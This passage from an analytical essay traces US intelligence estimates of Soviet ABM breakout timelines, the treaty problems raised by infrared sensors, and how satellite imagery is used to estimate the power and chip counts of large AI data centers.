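| 500 around Moscow | 1988 | 1989–91 | 1991 |
| 1,400, covering the western Soviet Union | 1988 | 1989–91 | 1991 |
| 2,000 nationwide | 1988 | 1990–92 | 1993 |
| 3,500 nationwide | 1991 | 1995–99 | 2000 |

In the fastest case, only the construction of launch sites limited the pace. In the middle case, the pace also depended on how quickly factories could make the smaller radars that guide interceptors. In the slowest case, the defense also could not extend beyond the western Soviet Union until new large radars were built in the interior. The head of Air Force intelligence considered the fastest case implausible because it would have taken too many resources from other military programs.

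The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union needed those interior radars. All accepted that the large radars on the border could technically supply tracking data to a missile defense. The CIA's own analysts and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought this would not be enough. Missiles could attack the border radars from behind, where they had no coverage, and nuclear explosions could blind them for minutes or hours because they worked at low frequencies. These analysts thought a defense beyond the western Soviet Union needed four or five new interior radars that worked at higher frequencies and covered all directions.

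The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and Army intelligence thought the border radars were adequate. They argued that a ballistic missile could hit an inland radar as easily as one on the border, and that bombers and cruise missiles would arrive too late to stop the border radars from tracking the first attack. They also pointed out that nuclear explosions over the interior would not affect radars facing outward.

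The value of the treaty's radar limits in the 1980s depended on which agency was right. If the CIA was right, the Soviet Union still had to build the slowest part of a nationwide defense, and nobody had seen work on it. If the DIA was right, the Soviet Union was close to finishing that part legally. Nine months later, American analysts found the radar near Krasnoyarsk. It was in the interior, but it covered only one sector and worked at the same low frequencies as the border radars, so it was a poor match for the radars the CIA had described.

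The main text put the likelihood of a breakout in the 1980s at "about 10 to 30 percent." Most agencies thought a breakout would provoke a large American buildup and leave the Soviet Union worse off. Army intelligence put the chance at 10 percent or less but thought it would rise in the 1990s. The State Department's bureau also considered a breakout unlikely and doubted that a defense built in the 1980s would matter much. The DIA gave no percentage but warned that the Soviet Union had taken nearly all the preparatory steps and that the other agencies might be underestimating the danger.

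These figures did not measure how well the defense would work, and the analysts had not modeled a battle with many warheads and interceptors. They doubted that Soviet leaders would trust the defense against a full American attack, but thought it might look valuable against weak and disorganized American retaliation after a Soviet first strike. The analysts therefore considered even a low probability of such a defense cause for concern.

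### Testimony and the territorial-defense charge

In June 1985 some of this work became public in distorted form, when newspapers reported on the latest secret estimate before a Senate hearing on Soviet strategic forces. *CIA Study Sees Soviet Near to Missile Defense* mentioned a range of projections, including one of 3,000 interceptors by the end of the decade. A senator at the hearing said The Washington Times had reported that a nationwide deployment was likely in 1986.

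Lawrence Gershwin, an intelligence officer, corrected this at the hearing, saying that the agencies had never judged such a deployment likely in the near term (Gershwin, 1986). He said the Soviet Union could have "a fairly large ABM deployment" by the early 1990s and had carefully provided itself with that option. In written answers, the intelligence officials said a nationwide defense would have well over 1,000 launchers, perhaps a few thousand. They had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union intended to exceed the limit of 100.

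The Reagan administration's compliance reports were more accusing, charging that the totality of Soviet ABM activities suggested the Soviet Union "may be preparing a defense of its national territory". This was the most serious charge possible under the treaty, because it concerned the basic ban in Article I. The George H. W. Bush administration repeated it in February 1990. Its evidence included the radar near Krasnoyarsk, the Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars, the use of air-defense radars during ABM tests, and two air-defense missiles with some ability against short-range missiles. It also cited the modernization of the Moscow system, which kept the world's only ABM interceptor production line running, and the eight other new warning radars, though it conceded that both appeared to be legal.

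The argument for adding these activities together was that they covered every part of a missile defense. Even if each was innocent, the Soviet Union would still end up with large radars, portable radars, an interceptor factory and a great many air-defense missiles. But a country that was only replacing old warning radars and modernizing its one permitted site would have done most of the same things, so the list was better evidence of what the Soviet Union could do than of what it planned. The word "may" also made the charge almost impossible to disprove, though the Bush administration acknowledged that the Soviet concessions over Krasnoyarsk and Gomel could change its judgment.

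Other officials were less worried. In 1988 General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that press reports of a breakout already under way were wrong. The same year, the SDI Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of Reagan's missile defense program, estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors until after 2000, even if the treaty ended at once. In 1989 Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defense for policy, told Congress that the Defense Department considered a breakout "unlikely" for at least half a decade. This judgment of likelihood does not show how long construction would have taken.

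The SDI Organization's estimate seems far more relaxed than the earlier ones, but most of the difference disappears when the estimates are compared by size and counted from the date of a Soviet decision or the end of the treaty:

| Date of estimate | Size of the defense | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, reported projection | 8,000–10,000 launchers | 8 |
| Late 1972 | Widespread | 5 or more |
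| October 1982 | 2,000 launchers | 6–11 |
| October 1982 | 3,500 launchers | 9–18 |
| June 1985 | Well over 1,000 launchers | About 5–8 |
| 1988, SDI Organization | Thousands of interceptors | More than 12 |

The SDI Organization's figure falls within the 1982 range for 3,500 launchers. It warrants some caution, because predicting a slow Soviet program made it seem safer for the United States to abandon the treaty and deploy its own defense. The reported 1972 projection is the outlier, with the Soviet Union building more than twice as many launchers as in the largest defense of the 1982 estimate, in less time than in that estimate's fastest case.

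### How long large radars actually took

These estimates can be checked against radars that the two countries really built.

| Radar | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog House, near Moscow | First sighting, 1962 | Exterior of first face complete, 1967 | About 5 years |
| Hen House at Mukachevo | First sighting, January 1973 | In service, January 1979 | 6 years |
| Pechora | Start of work, September 1975 | In service, 1984 | About 9 years |
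| Pushkino, near Moscow | Ground clearing, May 1978 | Still unfinished in 1983 | At least 4½ years |
| PAR and MSR near Grand Forks | Start of construction, spring 1970 | Full operation, October 1975 | About 5½ years |
| Thule | Contract, July 1983 | In service, June 1987 | About 4 years |

The Dog House figure understates the time needed to build a working radar. In the CIA's *Naro Fominsk Probable ABM Phased Array Radar Complex* (1967), analysts judged that the northwest face was probably complete on the outside, but they did not know how much equipment still had to be installed. The southeast face was about a year behind. Thule was the fastest of the group to build, partly because Raytheon could put the new radar on an existing platform.

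None of these programs was a crash effort, and Pechora ran years late, so a government in a hurry might have finished sooner. The 1982 analysts expected the pace to depend on urgency, but they still thought that new interior radars begun after a decision in 1982 would not be ready until the early 1990s.

The first Soviet interceptor sites were also slow to build. Two of the four launch complexes around Moscow, with 16 launchers each, took three and a half years and more than six years respectively. So in the 1960s, large radars were not clearly the slowest part of a Soviet missile defense to build. They became the likely bottleneck once the Soviet Union had transportable launch sites that crews could set up in months.

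### A breakout calculation

Suppose a nationwide defense needs n new large radars, each taking y years, and the country can build k of them at once. If it takes d years for the other side's analysts to notice the work and understand it, the warning time is

W = y⌈n/k⌉ − d

where ⌈n/k⌉ is the number of rounds of construction, rounded up to a whole number.

The CIA's analysts thought the Soviet Union needed four or five interior radars, so n is taken as 5. In 1982 the Soviet Union had five new border radars in operation or under construction, so it could probably have built five at once, and k is also 5. The work near Krasnoyarsk went unseen for about two years, so 2 is a reasonable value for d. If each radar took as long to build as the one at Pechora, the warning would be 9 − 2 = 7 years. If each took as long as the Grand Forks radars, it would be 3½ years. If the Soviet Union could build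 only two radars at a time, it would need three rounds of construction, and the warning would be more than 14 years even at the Grand Forks pace.

If the border radars are good enough, n is zero and the warning has to come from the launch sites and their smaller radars. In the 1982 estimate, going from the first extra launchers to a 2,000-launcher defense took three years in the fastest case and five to seven years in the middle case. American analysts noticed new launch sites quickly, at least around Moscow. At one site there, they saw no silos in October 1980 and identified some under construction in late February 1981. Half a year is therefore a cautious value for d.

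| Case | Slowest work | Time needed | Time before notice | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior radars needed, Pechora pace | Large radars | 9 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| Interior radars needed, Grand Forks pace | Large radars | 5½ years | 2 years | 3½ years |
| Border radars enough, middle pace | Smaller radars and launch sites | 5–7 years | ½ year | 4½–6½ years |
| Border radars enough, fastest pace | Launch sites | 3 years | ½ year | 2½ years |

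The first two cases assume that the launch sites are finished by the time the radars are. If the launch sites are built at the middle pace, the need for interior radars adds little warning unless those radars take as long to build as the one at Pechora. It adds between one and four and a half years of warning if the launch sites are built at the fastest pace. The radar limits were therefore most valuable against an opponent who could produce everything else quickly.

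There is no public official figure to compare with these results. The government removed the passage on the signs of a deployment from the 1982 estimate before releasing it, and Gershwin told the senators that he could not say in public how long detection would take.

### Whether the warning was long enough

The warning has to come early enough for the other side to decide on a response and carry it out. The United States put its first Minuteman III missiles into service in 1970 and had 550 of them five years later. Each carried three warheads in place of one, so the program added 1,100 warheads. A similar program would take six years, including a year to reach a decision. Only the Pechora case in the table is certain to leave that much time, although the first new missiles would be ready much earlier.

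Decoys are faster to field, because they fit on existing missiles and the United States had been designing and testing them since the late 1950s. If each of the 550 Minuteman III missiles released four convincing decoys, the defense would face 2,200 extra objects, more than the interceptors in a 2,000-launcher system. Light balloons are enough in space, but decoys have to be heavier against interceptors like Sprint, which work inside the atmosphere, and at some point it makes more sense to add a real warhead.

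If a decision took one year and fitting decoys took two, the United States would need three years to respond. The warning would then be long enough in every case except the fastest, where it would be half a year too short. Political delay like that in the Krasnoyarsk case could easily increase the shortfall.

An attack on the radars required no new weapons. The 1982 analysts thought hundreds of warheads might be needed to destroy all the radars supporting a nationwide defense with high confidence, though far fewer could open a corridor through it. The United States had more than 11,000 strategic warheads in 1990, so it could spare hundreds for the radars if it struck first, but less easily after a Soviet first strike.

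The United States had so many warheads partly because it had prepared for a breakout before there was a treaty. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, describes how planners in the 1960s prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, a Soviet defense stronger than even the highest intelligence estimates. By the late 1960s the resulting force could destroy half of the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, although the Defense Department considered 20 and 50 percent enough for deterrence. A country with that many spare warheads can absorb a surprise, but it has to pay for them every year. With reliable warning, it can wait for evidence of a breakout before buying them.

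By the end of the 1980s, the Pentagon did not seem to expect a Soviet breakout soon, judging by its budget requests. For fiscal year 1991, it requested $100 million for its main program on decoys and similar devices, about two percent of what it requested for SDI research.

### Two readings of the border radars

The remaining disagreement was over the new border radars. The DIA saw them as the part of a nationwide defense that was slow to build, and thought the Soviet Union was building them in advance. Robert Gates of the CIA leaned toward this view in a November 1986 speech, *The Soviets and SDI*. He said that because such radars take years to build, a finished network might let the Soviet Union "move rather quickly" to a nationwide defense. He had already told the Senate that any nationwide defense the Soviet Union deployed in the next several years would use this network and would be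 much less capable without it.

The other reading was that the radars were only for early warning. They stood at the border, as the treaty required, and several were at sites where older warning radars needed replacing. Gershwin told the senators that the new radars would be important to the Soviet Union for early warning alone.

Both readings could be true of the same radar. Even if one government built the ring purely for warning, a later one could use its tracking data for defense. More photographs of the border radars would not have settled the matter, because both purposes called for large, outward-facing antennas that could track many objects. The useful evidence lay elsewhere, in things that a planned nationwide defense would have needed but a warning network did not.

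One such sign would have been interceptors around the border radars. The 1982 analysts expected the Soviet Union to defend these radars if it relied on them in battle, because radars used only for warning needed less protection. Higher-frequency radars in the interior would have been even clearer evidence, as would factories producing more interceptors and guidance radars than Moscow's defense needed, or tests in which a border-type radar passed target data to a Flat Twin radar.

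In 1988 a Defense Department spokesman said there was no evidence of such mass production or tests. The absence of tests is the stronger point, because production is easier to hide. American intelligence watched the Soviet test ranges closely, and a defense that depends on passing data between radars needs a lot of practice. The DIA had argued in 1982 that the transportable system shared parts with the new Moscow defense, so at least some of the necessary factories already existed.

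### The estimates in hindsight

The Soviet Union never left the treaty and never deployed a nationwide defense. This outcome is consistent with the estimate of 10 to 30 percent, since an event with that probability usually does not happen. But it fits the lower odds given by the State Department's bureau and Army intelligence better than it fits the DIA's view. The construction schedules are harder to judge because they all started from a decision to build that the Soviet Union never made.

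Most of the forecasts that can be checked predicted faster construction than actually occurred. According to *'Dramatic' Soviet Weapons Buildup Seen*, a press report on the 1985 hearing, Gershwin expected the Soviet Union to have deployed all the components of a nationwide system by the end of the decade, including six large new radars. Only two of those radars, at Pechora and Gabala, ever entered service. Modernizing the Moscow system, with its 100 interceptors, took about 12 years. A Soviet government preparing for a breakout would have made a greater effort, but to meet the fastest 1982 estimate it would have had to build 20 times as many launchers in half the time.

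The agencies had also overrated one of the main components, the Flat Twin radar. In 1982 their views of the transportable system depended mainly on how well they thought Flat Twin could track warheads. In October 1991 the CIA subtitled a technical report on the radar "Not as Capable as Previously Believed".

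## Infrared sensors that could take over the work of big radars

The radar limits protected against breakout only as long as a missile defense needed large radars. By the mid-1980s the United States was developing infrared telescopes that might do some of the radars' work from an aircraft, a satellite or a rocket. The telescopes were not radars, so neither the three-million threshold nor the rule on border locations applied to them.

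A radar has to illuminate its target, but a warhead also gives off heat of its own. At room temperature this amounts to as much as 450 watts per square meter of surface, and a telescope with very cold detectors can pick it up against the cold background of space. The heat travels only one way, so the power that reaches the telescope is

P ∝ JA/R²

where J is the heat radiated toward the telescope, A the area of its mirror and R the distance. Doubling a telescope's range therefore takes four times the mirror area, if the detector noise stays the same, whereas doubling a radar's takes 16 times the potential. Infrared waves are also very short. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, a one-meter mirror can separate directions more than a thousand times as finely as Safeguard's Perimeter Acquisition Radar (PAR), whose antenna was about 40 meters across.

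### "Currently consisting of"

The negotiators had expected new technology. Article II describes the components of an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and the word "currently" made these examples from 1972. Article III banned every deployment it did not specifically allow, which ruled out new kinds of components even at the permitted sites.

Agreed Statement D, in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, covers future systems "based on other physical principles". If such systems included components "capable of substituting for ABM interceptor missiles, ABM launchers, or ABM radars", the two governments would discuss specific limits in the Standing Consultative Commission and adopt them by amending the treaty. Until then, neither side could deploy the systems.

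Statement D does not mention development or testing. Article V bans both for ABM components in the air or in space, but in October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that this ban covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. Its lawyers argued that Statement D would have been unnecessary if the other articles already applied to new devices. Opponents answered that the statement was still needed for new fixed, land-based systems, which each side could test but not deploy. Paul Nitze was the only American negotiator who accepted the administration's "broad" reading.

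The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) repeats the broad reading, but the administration kept its tests within the traditional reading, and Congress required it to do so from late 1987. An infrared sensor on an aircraft was therefore legal only if it could not substitute for an ABM radar.

### The Airborne Optical Adjunct

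The main test of this rule was the Airborne Optical Adjunct, an infrared telescope in a large cupola on top of a Boeing 767. The Army awarded the contract in July 1984. A year later the contractor warned of a possible overrun of about $103 million, and the Army canceled one of the sensors, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986). The remaining sensor had more than 30,000 detectors working in three infrared bands.

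The telescope had to fly because water vapor in the lower atmosphere absorbs much of the infrared. From 12 km up, it could also, in principle, see a warhead at a height of 100 km from about 1,500 km away, some 400 km farther than a radar on the ground could.

The aircraft could do some of the work of an acquisition radar such as the PAR better than the radar itself, and some of it worse:

| Task | PAR | Airborne Optical Adjunct |
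|---|---|---|
| Searching a wide sector | Continuously, without help | Only a small area at a time |
| Measuring direction | With a beam about one degree wide | Much more finely |
| Measuring distance | Directly, from the travel time of the echo | Only by calculation |
| Sorting warheads from decoys | From their echoes | From their heat in three bands |
| Passing tracks to another radar | Yes | Yes |

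The lack of a direct distance measurement was a real handicap, but engineers had ways around it. Two telescopes a distance B apart can triangulate, with an error of roughly

δR ≈ R²δθ/B

where δθ is the error in the measured direction. If the telescopes are 500 km apart, the target is 1,000 km away and δθ is 50 millionths of a radian, the error is about 100 meters. A single telescope can estimate the distance from the way gravity bends the target's path, but this takes longer and is less accurate. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization was also planning to add a laser that would measure distance directly.

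According to early official descriptions, the aircraft would do nearly everything an acquisition radar does. It would find targets at long range, track them, pick out the warheads and "hand over these targets to a ground-based radar". Critics pointed out that the treaty banned an airborne component that could do this. In a 1988 letter to Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, officials wrote that the aircraft could not perform "the basic radar functions of acquisition and closed loop tracking". (In closed-loop tracking, a sensor uses its own measurements to stay pointed at the target.) The officials blamed the aircraft's small field of view, its computers and the aircraft itself.

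This was hard to reconcile with their other statements. In its report to Congress that April, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization still planned to test "acquisition, tracking and handover" between the aircraft and a new ground radar at Kwajalein. A year later, officials announced that they were adding the closed-loop tracking the aircraft had lacked.

According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the treaty kept the aircraft from communicating directly with an interceptor but let it send data to a radar on the ground. The program considered the aircraft an "adjunct" because it helped a radar instead of replacing one, though that word does not appear in the treaty. The same reasoning would have exempted the PAR, which also guided no interceptors and passed its data to another radar. Yet the treaty counted the PAR as one of the two large ABM radars at Grand Forks.

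The argument about search was stronger. The PAR could watch its sector day and night, while the aircraft could stay up only for hours and its crew needed to know roughly where to look. The aircraft as built was probably not a substitute for the PAR. But satellites that detected missile launches could have supplied that information, and several aircraft could have taken turns. The prototype was a step toward a working substitute, even if it did not itself violate the treaty.

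It was also slow to build. Workers were still installing the detectors almost four years after the contract, about as long as Raytheon had needed to build the whole radar at Thule. But later copies would presumably have taken less time, and the work took place in a hangar. A finished fleet could also have flown to stations anywhere in the country within a day, which would have made the treaty's rules on location useless.

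### Satellites and interceptors that guide themselves

Reagan's SDI program also planned to put similar telescopes in space. The Boost Surveillance and Tracking System would watch rockets from high orbit while their engines burned, and the Space Surveillance and Tracking System would track warheads from lower orbits. Pairs of rockets could carry up more telescopes during an attack.

John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, had proposed counting such a satellite as an ABM component if its data could "permit launching an ABM interceptor without relying on other ABM tracking sensors". The lower satellites would have met this test, because the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization assigned them the tracking "necessary to commit weapon systems". Each was to process about 100,000 objects at once, compared with a little over 1,000 for a Safeguard processor. Officials argued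 that the first high-orbit satellite's computers and communications would not be good enough to direct interceptors.

New interceptors weakened the radar limits in another way. Spartan and Sprint relied on ground radar, but in 1984 an American interceptor used its own infrared sensor to home in on a reentry vehicle in space and destroy it by collision. If such an interceptor detects the warhead 100 seconds before impact and can add 200 meters per second of sideways speed, it can correct an error of up to 20 km. That would be enough to correct for a border radar's tracking error of about 15 km for a warhead aimed far inland.

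A warning radar that the treaty allows could therefore be good enough for interceptors of this kind, much as more efficient training could let smaller data centers do the work of larger ones. The country would still need a large radar, but it might not need the additional radars whose construction would have revealed a breakout.

By 1990 SDI planners wanted more than 4,000 small interceptors in orbit, known as "brilliant pebbles", which would find their targets without an ABM radar. The planners intended to launch test interceptors from Kwajalein and let them fall back without entering orbit, so that the tests would not count as space-based. The secret agreed statement of 1978 called for discussions if either side gave an interceptor the ability to work without an ABM radar, but the United States had declined to hold them.

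### Why the new sensors were harder to verify

An infrared telescope only receives heat, so it gives off no signal for the other side to record. Its mirror may be a meter or two across. The cupola and window on the Boeing 767 were easy to see but revealed little about what the sensor could do. That depended on the detectors, computers and data links, all of which an owner could improve without changing the outside of the aircraft. The same was true of a satellite once it was in orbit.

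The detectors in infrared sensors were slow to make, as a chokepoint has to be. In 1988, according to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, manufacturers could make only tens of acceptable chips a month for one leading type of detector, and about 99 percent of their output failed. But the detectors were not hard to hide, since satellites could not see inside the factories that made them, and engineers expected to produce 10 to 30 times as many before long.

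The treaty's rules on testing applied too late in a sensor's development to help much. The United States held that banned "development" began with field tests, partly because satellites could not reliably detect the construction of a prototype. A large radar is visible for years during construction before it is tested, but the first sign of an infrared telescope might be its first test.

### Proposed repairs

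By 1990, American supporters of the treaty had suggested several ways to extend it to infrared sensors, but they did not expect any single rule to be enough.

| Proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Keep listed infrared sensors at least 1,000 km from ABM tests, and farther if they are in space | Engineers could practice on ordinary missile tests; satellites pass over test ranges anyway |
| Ban encrypted data from these sensors during tests | Both militaries wanted to keep the data secret |
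| Require notice and data on satellites with large mirrors, and ban only those above a much higher threshold | Astronomy and satellite tracking need mirrors of similar size |
| Keep satellites with large mirrors below 500 km, where they are easier to attack | Useful satellites for other purposes would be just as exposed |
| Ban all ABM systems and tests | Moscow would lose its existing defense, and the United States its test program |

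Like the border rule, the fourth proposal would have left permitted sensors exposed to attack. The threshold on mirror size was modeled on the three-million limit for radars but was less reliable, because a large mirror could belong to an astronomical telescope. Limits on testing were more promising, since a defense that had never practiced passing tracks from telescopes to interceptors would be hard to trust. But they gave less warning than a ban on construction, because a country could finish the equipment before breaking the rule.

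The two governments adopted none of these proposals. American negotiators wanted to exempt the sensors altogether. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became secretary of defense, said that whoever wrote that proposal was "not watching over U.S. long-term military interests", because the exemption would also cover Soviet sensors.

### What later defenses used

Infrared satellites took much longer to arrive than either side of this debate expected. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a history of these programs, the Pentagon canceled the flight experiments for the lower satellites, planned a smaller and cheaper constellation, and renamed the program Brilliant Eyes in July 1990. Two demonstration satellites went into orbit in September 2009. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, said the next design was to follow missiles from the release of their warheads through reentry, but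 the Defense Department dropped it in 2013 before launching any satellites.

The Boeing 767 never became part of a working defense. By the late 1990s it was a flying laboratory for other sensors, including the seeker of a Navy interceptor (Boeing, 1998). In a later test, that seeker found two missiles using tracks from a ground radar (*AST, SM-3 successfully track missiles in test*, 2002).

Ground radars also remained important in SDI's own plans. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, doubted that the planned infrared sensors could recognize any decoys except the most primitive ones. Meanwhile, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization was doubling the transmitter power of its new ground radar and enlarging the antenna so that the radar could help interceptors in space.

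When the United States left the treaty, it planned to deploy its first new defenses in 2004–2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). These defenses paired infrared seekers on the interceptors with Cobra Dane and the converted warning radars, the combination that had threatened the treaty's limits in the 1980s. They were meant to stop a few missiles, so they are not evidence that the same radars could have managed a battle against thousands of Soviet warheads.

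Large ground radars were still necessary in 2025. That June, the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, built to tell warheads from decoys, tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile. But satellites were beginning to take on more of the work. The United States launched two satellites with more precise infrared tracking in February 2024. In January 2025, President Trump ordered faster deployment of such satellites, along with interceptors in orbit, for a new nationwide missile defense.

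Missile defenses thus still needed large radars more than two decades after the treaty ended. But by the 2000s, radar construction could no longer give reliable warning of a planned defense, because the United States could build a limited one around existing radars.

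## What satellites can show of large AI data centers

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of these chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. Like the large radars of the 1970s and 1980s, these sites cover a lot of ground and cannot move. Researchers outside government now follow their construction in satellite photographs that anyone can buy.

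### Buildings, power and heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center ends up as heat, so most of the equipment visible from above is there to supply power or remove heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the main features and the ways they can mislead an analyst:

| Feature | Appearance from above | Possible confusion |
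|---|---|---|
| Data halls | Largest buildings on the site, with flat, pale roofs | Warehouses look similar, apart from their loading areas |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with rows of large round fans | Some designs have no obvious outdoor cooling |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors |
| Backup generators | Rows of container-like boxes without fans | Few distinctive details |
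| Substations | Gray lots with transformers and steel frames | May serve a neighbor or stand inside a building |
| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be far from the site |

Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 cm or less to identify these features, and sharper ones to count the fans on a chiller. Before the roof goes on, they can also photograph the foundations and estimate how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

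Thermal images could show whether a finished building is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes them at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, but the Federation's study used only ordinary photographs, which offer weaker clues. *Huawei Horinger*, a site profile by the research group Epoch AI, infers that cooling towers at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia were running from water vapor and colored smears on the fans. The smears appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment while the fan turns.

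### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation's study compared images of two sites with what their owners and local authorities had published. The first was a 100-megawatt (MW) data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free satellite image taken the day before confirmed this by showing disturbed earth inside a new perimeter.

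Khazna's later statements fit the images less well. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that even the foundations were unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, and the image was 18 days old when the statement came out. But the frame was still nearing completion in August, so the claim was almost certainly premature. The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, which fits the pace of work in the images much better.

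The other site was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built for 200,000 accelerators. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of them. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study's author inferred that it had the same capacity. This estimate matched the utility's plans, but it was more a consistency check than a prediction, because the utility had announced those plans five months before the image was taken.

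The clearest discrepancy at Memphis was between xAI's permits, which allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, and a photograph taken from a chartered airplane in the spring of 2025, which showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in October only 12 were visible. Someone could also have counted the turbines in satellite images, but would first have had to think of checking the site.

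Musk also overstated progress at a second Memphis site, Colossus 2. In January 2026 he announced that it had reached one gigawatt (1,000 MW). A satellite image suggested it had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* doesn't put the site close to a gigawatt until June. In all these cases the companies exaggerated their progress. A government trying to hide a data center would have the opposite motive, and would not publish permits or announcements to compare with the images.

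### Epoch AI's survey

Epoch AI runs the largest public effort of this kind. Its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, and only then turn to satellite images, permits and company documents, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For example, they found an Amazon site in Mississippi because they had already read that the company was building in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

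In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers and their network, excluding cooling. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide partly because the world total has to be derived from estimates of chip sales.

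The largest sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's newest ranking lists Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW of IT power, followed by Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW), the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta (636 MW). The record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

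To estimate a site's power, the researchers identify its cooling equipment, count the units and multiply by a typical capacity for equipment of that size, derived from the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

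Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. In theory, cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

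Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records another correction in April 2026. An industry expert had told the group that a tent-like building at Prometheus was not for AI and that the group had assigned 129,000 accelerators to the wrong buildings. Photographs of the outside would not have revealed the mistake, and correcting it lowered the estimate of the site's eventual capacity by about a sixth.

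### From an image to a number of chips

To get from cooling equipment to a number of chips, Epoch AI uses two formulas:

IT power = (number of cooling units × capacity per unit) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. The overheads in the second formula cover the other parts of the servers, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the network that connects them. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, these overheads multiply the power of the accelerator alone by 1.74.

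Colossus 2 provides a test. On September 8, 2025, 121 air-cooled chillers were visible there, enough by Epoch AI's estimate to support 200 MW. The power per chip can come from Abilene, where a building with 103 MW of IT power holds 50,000 GB200 accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is 2.06 kilowatts each, overheads included. If the 200 MW is taken as IT power, the result is

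200,000 kW / 2.06 kW ≈ 97,000 chips

With an error of up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the IT power is between 143 and 280 MW, and the number of chips is between about 69,000 and 136,000. SpaceX later stated in a stock market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 of these chips. The central estimate was 12 percent too low, which is a good result for a calculation based on a photograph of cooling equipment.

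Analysts usually compare sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would match a site's peak performance. One GB200 accelerator counts as about 2.5, so the estimate becomes 245,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 175,000 to 344,000.

This calculation assumes that the analyst knows which chips are inside. The same 200 MW could support very different amounts of compute with other chips. The ratios below also use Epoch AI's figures from *Colossus 1* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*:

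| Chips | Site used for the ratio | H100-equivalents on 200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | Abilene | 245,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | New Carlisle | 151,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1, in 2024 | 144,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | Horinger | 95,000 |

The highest figure is more than two and a half times the lowest, a wider spread than the factor of 1.4 in the power estimate. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a data center uses, it infers them from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time. The power estimate comes from satellite images, but much of the other information comes from sales records.

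A substation is a less reliable starting point. In the spring of 2025 the first Colossus site received 150 MW from the grid. A typical site needs up to 1.4 times its IT power to cover cooling and other losses, which leaves as little as 107 MW for the computers. At Colossus 1's 1.39 kW per H100, that is enough for 77,000 chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the site already had 200,000. The gas turbines presumably made up most of the difference, so an analyst has to count every source of power.

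### Construction times and warning

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing or other work on the site. The table uses Epoch AI's site profiles, including *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Some operating dates are estimates.

| Site | Start of visible work | First operation | Time | IT power at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, in a former factory | April 2024 | August 2024 | 3½ months | 35 MW |
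| Colossus 2, beside an existing building | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | 239 MW |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 103 MW |
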